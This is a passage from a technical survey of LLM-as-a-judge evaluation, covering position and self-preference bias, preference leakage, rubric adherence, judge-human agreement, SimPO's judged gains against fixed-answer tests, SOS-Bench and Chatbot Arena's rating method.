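The direction of the bias varies too. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, and its pick depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 4.1 points for the same model on chat answers, so a judge with little position bias on one task may have much more on another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries without the option of a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

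The remedy is the one Zheng and colleagues used, asking twice with the order swapped. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple model of why this works. Score each verdict from −2 to +2 by how strongly it favors whichever answer comes first. A preference for the tested answer, $q$, changes sign when that answer moves to second place, but a preference for the first position, $b$, does not:

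$$m_{\text{first}} = q + b, \qquad m_{\text{second}} = -q + b$$

Half the difference between the two scores gives $q$, and half their sum gives $b$. A DeepSeek judge compared 500 answers with a fixed reference answer. It preferred the reference answer ($q$ = −0.52), but it also favored whichever answer came second, nearly two-thirds as strongly ($b$ = −0.33).

AlpacaEval judges each pair of answers once, in random order, so position bias favors neither model on average, but it still makes the benchmark less sensitive to differences between models. Suppose a judge decides purely by position on 20% of prompts. A model that would win 70% of the time on merit gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%, and one that would win 50% still gets 50%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 16. Two judges with different amounts of position bias will therefore report different gaps even if they agree on the merits of every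 answer.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order measures random variation but not position bias. A judge that always chooses the same slot is perfectly repeatable, and in the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had both the most repeatable verdicts and the largest position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with two judges and 29 questions, 13.6% of verdicts changed on repetition. Individual verdicts also changed between runs in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), but the same model won overall in all ten runs, in either order. The two models differed clearly in quality, so this is weak evidence about close contests.

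### Judges that favor their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor answers it wrote itself, and swapping the order does nothing about it. Dubois and colleagues looked for it by scoring the same answers with three judges. These are the LC win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's score | Mistral Large's score | GPT-4 (June 2023)'s score | GPT-3.5 Turbo's score |
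|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Changing the judge shifted the win rates a lot but left the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each scored themselves higher than GPT-4 Turbo had scored them, yet both still rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. Self-preference can explain only part of Mistral Large's 12.8-point gain from judging itself, because it also scored the other three models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo had.

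The order of very different models is stable across judges, but the gaps between them can change by several points. Mistral Large led the 2023 version of GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 7.7 when Claude was, and by 11.2 when Mistral Large was. As with the Arena correlation, the stable order is therefore little help in evaluating a two-point gain from a new training method.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) faults early studies for not separating this from bias. One way around the problem is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Every judge favored its own answers in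 this way, including some whose answers were among the weakest.

A judge probably recognizes its own work by style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so the sets did not reveal any model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the sets were unlabeled. When they were labeled, the judges raised scores for selections marked as their own and lowered scores for those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. AlpacaEval's judge sees no such labels, so style is the likelier cue. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since it reports stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

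If a judge model's preference for its own answers comes from their style, another model can benefit by writing in that style. The easiest way to learn it is to train on the judge's answers.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. For both students, they used versions without instruction training to avoid traces of other teachers. The teachers then judged pairs of students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

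On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. Each judge favored its own student, so the choice of judge determined which model ranked higher.

The *preference leakage score* measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a share of that average. The averages here are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's:

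$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1 - 45.95}{45.95} + \frac{63.2 - 54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%$$

The scores for all the pairs were:

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
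| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so a pair with identical tastes would get zero even if both overrated both students. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore do not show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges. To see which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Gemini was the most biased toward its student, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Gemini does not account for all the bias, however, since pairing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave average scores of 10.4% and 11.7% for the two students.

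The judge need not be the teacher itself. Li and colleagues varied the relationship, using Mistral 7B students and averaging over the two benchmarks:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4o teaches, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9% |
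| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o teaches, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are the most striking because the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model almost undiminished. A developer who trains on a public dataset may not know which model was used to train the one that generated the data.

The leak seems to come largely from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were little better than chance at identifying their students' answers, although a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Telling a judge to be impartial did not reduce the bias, but correcting its verdicts with a held-out set of examples more than halved it.

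### When one model labels the data and judges the test

GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2.0's default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. A policy trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore sees new prompts, but its score depends on preferences from nearly the same source as those it was trained on.

Holding the preferences fixed between training and evaluation is useful only for testing whether a policy applies what it learned to unfamiliar prompts. A high score is then weak evidence that people, or a judge with different preferences, would like the answers.

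The effect on DPO policies is probably modest. In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, the teachers only chose between two answers, and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.7% on Arena-Hard, plausibly because a choice between two answers conveys much less of a teacher's style than a full answer does. At win rates near 50%, a score of 2.7% means the two judges differ by about 2.7 points on the same student. That is small compared with the fine-tuning results, but the reported gains from some new training methods are no larger. Li and colleagues used only one pair of judges in this experiment, and they did not combine DPO with a judge from the labeler's family, which is the situation with UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval.

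### What Arena-Hard's judges base their verdicts on

Arena-Hard's judge compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-step scale. Strong verdicts count three times as much as mild ones, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into a rating for each model. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, gave four judges a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judges scored each criterion and then gave an overall verdict. If a judge follows the rubric, its five scores $f_{ij}$ should predict its overall verdict $o_i$ in a regression:

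$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Even after Feuer and colleagues added squared terms and interactions, the criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning on and about 90% with it off.

This is good evidence that these judges did not follow the rubric closely, but weaker evidence that Arena-Hard's rankings are wrong. The unexplained part includes both random variation and the effect of unstated criteria, and only the random variation averages out over 500 prompts. All four judges were also small or old models.

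For most pairs of criteria, the models' rankings also correlated above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues take as a sign that the judges could not distinguish between the criteria. Some correlation is expected, since a better model tends to be better at most things. Conciseness was the exception. The judges scored it separately, but it had little effect on their overall verdicts.

After the conversion to ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the underlying uncertainty. Averaging over many prompts would raise the 99.8% figure whether or not the judges had a consistent bias.

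### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

Companies retire commercial judge models on their own schedules, which gives researchers good reason to fine-tune their own judges. A fine-tuned judge faces prompt shift and response shift, as a reward model does. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both on olympiad-style math problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not use differences in style between models to pick the correct one. A verdict counted only if it was right with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

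Judges trained on the answers of older, weaker models scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the answers of newer, stronger ones. Even before fine-tuning, the same judges scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers, so part of the drop is not due to training. Stronger models' mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Retraining on newer answers raised scores on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. This gain is a cleaner measure of how much outdated training data hurts a judge, because the test stays the same. Retraining did little harm on older answers, where the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones.

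Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar questions. A judge built on Mistral 24B scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on questions it had never seen. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored about 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions were no harder. Roughly ten points of its accuracy on the familiar questions came from having trained on those same questions. Training still nearly doubled its accuracy on unseen questions, so what it learned did generalize, though incompletely.

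On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broader knowledge, the losses were smaller, at most 1.8 points for newer answers and 4.5 for unseen questions. Both tests have answer keys, so it is unclear how much better or worse a fine-tuned judge would do on requests with no single right answer.

### What agreement proves

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with expert verdicts on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On the pairs that people had not called ties, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. GPT-4 had already reached more than 80% in 2023.

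Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judges' kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51, which looks much worse than 85% agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it, because with three equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

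The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include. Suppose people call a tie on 20% of pairs and the judge never does. If they agree on 85% of the other pairs, they agree on 68% of all pairs, and kappa is about 0.47. If so, judges are fairly good at picking the answer people prefer but poor at identifying ties.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 83%, 84% and 85% of the time. These percentages may have little room to rise, because people agree with each other only about as often. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same three models scored 67%, 81% and 96%. Judges have become much better at finding the correct answer, but their agreement with human preferences has barely increased. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems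 under Rating Indeterminacy* that many items allow more than one valid rating, which makes a single human label a poor standard for them.

A judge can also agree with people without assessing the quality under test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges that were blind to that quality reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still misjudge unusual ones. NullModel gives every prompt the same reply, yet it has an 86.5% LC win rate.

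Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the judges may make the same mistakes. If each judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If they make identical errors, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 80%, so the second judge adds no information.

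Choosing judges from different companies reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the judges' training texts overlap, as the University of New Hampshire blog post *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* notes. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which come from different companies, gave each other's students nearly the same win rates. Only human labels showed that GPT-4o was more biased.

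## SimPO's win-rate gains and what other tests show

If a benchmark's judge favors a certain style, a training method can score well for little more than producing that style. SimPO (simple preference optimization) is a useful case because its reputation is based on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, but the same models have also been tested on questions with fixed answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for DPO and reported leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

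### What SimPO changes in DPO

SimPO drops the reference model from DPO's implicit reward and uses the policy's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a *target margin*.

The argument for dropping the reference model is that the policy generates text without one. DPO can raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to the rejected one and still leave it the less probable of the two. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked correctly.

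Dividing by length matters because each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A 100-token answer averaging −0.8 per token totals −80, and a 60-token answer averaging −1.0 totals −60, so the shorter answer has the higher total despite its lower average. Without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long text whenever the preferred answer is the longer one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral 7B policy's LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and contained long repetitive stretches.

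SimPO's margin, $\gamma$, is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. With $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, and average log-probabilities per token of −0.8 for the preferred answer and −1.0 for the other, the ranking is correct but the scaled gap is only 0.4. The loss is therefore 1.04, compared with 0.51 without the margin. To meet the margin, the averages must differ by 0.5, which makes the preferred answer's tokens about 1.65 times as probable as the other's, on a geometric average. Raising $\gamma$ kept improving accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell.

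DPO has an implicit margin. Its loss uses the same difference in log-probabilities as SimPO's, without the division by length, and subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$, so the margin depends on the reference model and differs for every pair. Zhao and colleagues therefore interpret SimPO's $\gamma$ as a constant substitute for the reference model. In their experiments, adding a further margin to DPO steadily lowered its scores.

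Length normalization may be the more important half of SimPO. Adding it to DPO raised one Mistral policy's LC win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, but lowered the rate in a second Mistral setup from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the first dataset, whereas preferred and rejected answers in the second were about equally long.

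### The judged gains

Meng and colleagues trained policies in two ways. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, in which other models wrote the answers. In the Instruct setup, they started from the released chat versions and kept only UltraFeedback's prompts. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and the worst. Training the policy on its own answers greatly reduces response shift. Later runs used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both benchmarks, and a closely related model had labeled the pairs used to train the Base policies.

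Each cell gives DPO's result first and SimPO's second:

| Setup | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 15.1 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 20.8 | 1,477 / 1,868 | 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 26.8 / 32.1 | 24.9 / 34.8 | 1,808 / 2,193 | 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 18.2 / 22.0 | 15.5 / 20.3 | 1,585 / 1,795 | 15.9 / 23.4 |
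| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, PairRM | 40.3 / 44.7 | 37.9 / 40.5 | 1,883 / 1,825 | 32.6 / 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 48.2 / 53.7 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 2,000 / 1,777 | 35.2 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 67.8 / 72.4 | – / 65.9 | – / 1,833 | 58.9 / 59.1 |

SimPO leads on both benchmarks in every row, though its Arena-Hard lead is small in the last three. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO barely exploits length, because its LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But the LC rate isn't higher in the second row, and even a consistent difference would be weak evidence, since the correction tends to raise the score of any model that writes less than GPT-4 Turbo.

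Comparing SimPO with DPO is more informative. In the first three rows, SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer, and correcting for length cut its lead from 8.3, 9.9 and 4.8 points to 6.4, 5.3 and 3.8. Length therefore explains less than half of the raw lead in each case. With ArmoRM labels, the raw win rates are identical, so SimPO's entire 5.5-point lead comes from the correction for its shorter answers.

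In this comparison, the choice of preference labels affected the win rate more than the choice of loss function. Replacing PairRM's labels with ArmoRM's raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, which put DPO above SimPO trained on PairRM's labels. Meng and colleagues note that better data and a stronger starting model shrink the differences between methods.

SimPO also had more chances to find a good setting, because its search grid had 48 combinations of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and learning rate, compared with 12 for DPO. If luck alone separated the settings, as in the earlier example of ten settings, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.9 points, which is too little to explain leads of 4 to 6 points. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also notes that SimPO benefits from an extra setting to tune.

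### The same models on tests with fixed answers

Meng and colleagues ran the first five pairs of policies on six standard tests, mostly of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Scores are in percent:

| Setup | GSM8K before | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, SimPO | Six-test average before | Average, DPO | Average, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 59.3 |
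| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, PairRM | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 67.7 |

SimPO clearly beats DPO on the judged benchmarks, but its lead mostly disappears on the other tests. The two methods' averages there differ by 0.6 points or less in four setups and by 1.4 in the fifth. Math scores fell by 5 to 18 points after SimPO across the five setups, and by similar amounts after DPO in most of them.

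In contrast, SimPO raised scores by 2 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with similar prompts, because UltraFeedback draws some of its prompts from truthfulness tests.

After other researchers complained about the released Llama model, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower learning rates. They scored these versions with a different evaluation tool, so the math figures are not comparable with those above:

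| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LC win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Math scores fell by 1.5 points over the first 18.6 points of win-rate gain. Over the last 9.1 points, math fell by another 19.6 and general knowledge by 7.4. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval would still pick the last row, because it has the highest win rate.

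SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the learning rate is important for limiting that movement. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that it is unsafe to keep training with SimPO until the loss stops improving. Meng and colleagues tried adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers. In the ArmoRM setup, this raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the LC win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

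The trade-off doesn't appear in every model. Gemma 2 9B's LC win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its GSM8K score rose from 87.4% to 88.0% and its MMLU score fell from 72.7% to 72.2%. Changing the learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the two starting models but do not identify it.

### SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about preference training in general. They list SimPO among the methods whose main evidence came only from LLM judges (SimPO's GSM8K results are in an appendix). Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 questions that have known answers, into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. About 129,000 of the questions concern safety and only 740 concern instruction following, so the instruction-following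 scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

Among eight leading models on public leaderboards, scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of fixed-answer tests, correlated at 0.94. Scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which are both judged benchmarks, correlated at 0.81, but Arena-Hard's correlation was only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Correlations among leading models also tend to be low because the models differ so little.

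The training experiments are better evidence. Feuer and colleagues took three Llama 3 8B models, fine-tuned on different datasets, and compared each with a version that also had DPO training on UltraFeedback:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
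| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Each time, the judged score rose and the knowledge score fell by more than its margin of error. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judged preferences do not correlate with the concrete measures, but this table does not support a claim that strong. The Magpie model had the largest judged gain and also the largest gains in safety and instruction following. A one-point change in win rate is also not equivalent to a one-point change in accuracy.

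Their comparison of five training methods on the UltraChat model fits the conclusion better, though it did not include SimPO. IPO, DPO and R-DPO had the highest Arena-Hard scores (13.6 to 15.7) and the lowest knowledge scores (21.3 to 21.7). ORPO and KTO scored lower on Arena-Hard (10.6 to 11.5) but higher on knowledge (22.1 to 23.6) and instruction following.

### How much judges cared about being right

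To find out what drove the verdicts, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These figures do not show how much weight each criterion carried, because a judge who rated style, completeness and correctness from a single overall impression would produce high correlations for all three. A factor analysis of GPT-4o's ratings found that these three scores mostly moved together.

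Altering the answers is a more direct test. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best model and damaged them in one way at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm seven times as heavily as a factual error, which is an odd weighting for a test of a useful assistant. But the two changes were not equally large. In the published example, the sarcasm runs through every paragraph, while the error reverses one piece of advice in an answer of several hundred words, telling the reader to format data inconsistently. The compressed version also lost helpful detail, so some of its penalty was fair. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer judges, which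 score much higher on JudgeBench, would probably penalize the error more.

### Is helpfulness a separate quality?

Defenders of judged benchmarks can reply that a low correlation with tests of math or facts is expected and doesn't discredit these benchmarks, because they measure open-ended help. Someone who wants an email to a landlord, they would argue, doesn't care how the model does on grade-school math.

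Gemma 2 improved greatly on the judged benchmarks, but its math and knowledge scores barely changed. When Meng and colleagues entered the SimPO version in Chatbot Arena, it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model, so human voters saw an improvement too. They report no Arena result for the DPO version, so the votes are better evidence that preference training helps than that SimPO beats DPO.

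Scores on fixed-answer tests can also depend on style. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, scored a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model at 10.7% on GSM8K when the answer had to be in the expected format, and at 62.9% when any format was accepted. Meng and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in prompt format contributed to their math losses. Format probably doesn't explain everything, since MMLU also fell at the highest learning rate, but the true loss of ability may be smaller than 20 points.

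The reply works less well as a defense of the Llama results. A loss in one quality isn't acceptable just because that quality is separate from another, and users do ask math questions. Arena-Hard itself consists largely of technical problems, where an answer with a wrong step isn't helpful however well it reads. Instruction following, a part of helpfulness that a program can check, showed no clear gain from DPO in SOS-Bench. The argument justifies reporting a win rate alongside other tests, but not alone.

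### Does the ranking survive equal tuning?

In other tests on judged benchmarks, SimPO mostly stays near the top but no longer has a clear lead. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using the same starting models and the same UltraChat and UltraFeedback data, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates tried for each method. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard scores were 21.5% for SimPO, 20.9% for ORPO, 19.1% for IPO and 19.0% for DPO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

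SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points in the closest setup that Meng and colleagues used. In the results from Gorbatovski and colleagues, the lead is 2.5 points and the intervals overlap. They conclude that every tuned method does about as well as DPO or worse. That slightly understates SimPO's performance, but it fits their results much better than saying SimPO clearly won.

Other methods' results changed more. ORPO scored 10.8% on Arena-Hard in Meng and colleagues' experiments, compared with 15.9% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues split ORPO's supervised loss into a separate first stage and added a tunable $\beta$, ORPO became the best method overall at this size. On Mistral 7B, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score and IPO had the highest LC win rate. On a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts, SimPO won 91.6% of its comparisons and DPO won 91.2%.

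The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses did hold up. *Pairwise* losses, such as those of DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. *Pointwise* losses push the preferred answer's score up and the other's down separately. On both larger models, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training wastes capacity on shifting both scores for a prompt together, which leaves their order unchanged.

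Rankings can change even between two judged benchmarks. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent about 100 loss functions. The one with the best MT-Bench score beat DPO on that benchmark, 7.98 to 7.89, but had a lower LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 11.4% to DPO's 12.8%. Luck probably inflated its MT-Bench score, because it was selected as the highest of so many.

Li's comparison scores answers by exact match instead of using judges. It covers about 240 training runs of Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the other 19 variants significantly beat DPO's 49.8%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO.

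The first SimPO result mostly reflects its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so to meet the margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5, which makes its tokens typically 148 times as probable. Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of at least 2. The lack of winners is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant with five runs each and a strict correction for 19 comparisons.

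At 7 billion parameters, much of SimPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from formatting. SimPO scored 9.4 points higher when the format had to be right, but only about 0.6 points higher when any format was accepted.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on problems unlike those used in training. The main methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 0.5 on average across three tests of general reasoning. On the general tests, no method changed the model's starting score by more than 0.3 points, so the methods' scores could hardly differ.

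## Chatbot Arena votes, style control and Llama 4

The usual defense of a judged benchmark is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the Arena, and Arena-Hard has a similar one. PPE, a benchmark for reward models, uses Arena votes as its human labels. How much this agreement proves depends on what the votes measure and how small a difference a correlation can detect.

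### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. The site later changed its name to LMArena and, in early 2026, to Arena.

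The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, with whole models in place of single answers. The fit looks for the scores that best predict all the votes at once, so it can compare two models that never met through the opponents they share. Because the site shows some pairs more often than others, each vote counts in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. The published ratings use the scale of chess ratings:

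$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 4,800 such votes for a 10-point lead to reach two standard errors, and about 120,000 for a 2-point lead.

Arena therefore gives each model a *rank spread* as well as a rank. The best rank in the spread counts only the models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own as ahead of it. The worst rank counts every model whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. These intervals overlap, so the two models were effectively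 tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) also shows that removing as few as three votes in 100,000 (0.003%) can change which model comes first.

The voters have also changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, which is reassuring for the ratings because they depend on relative judgments.

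### Style control

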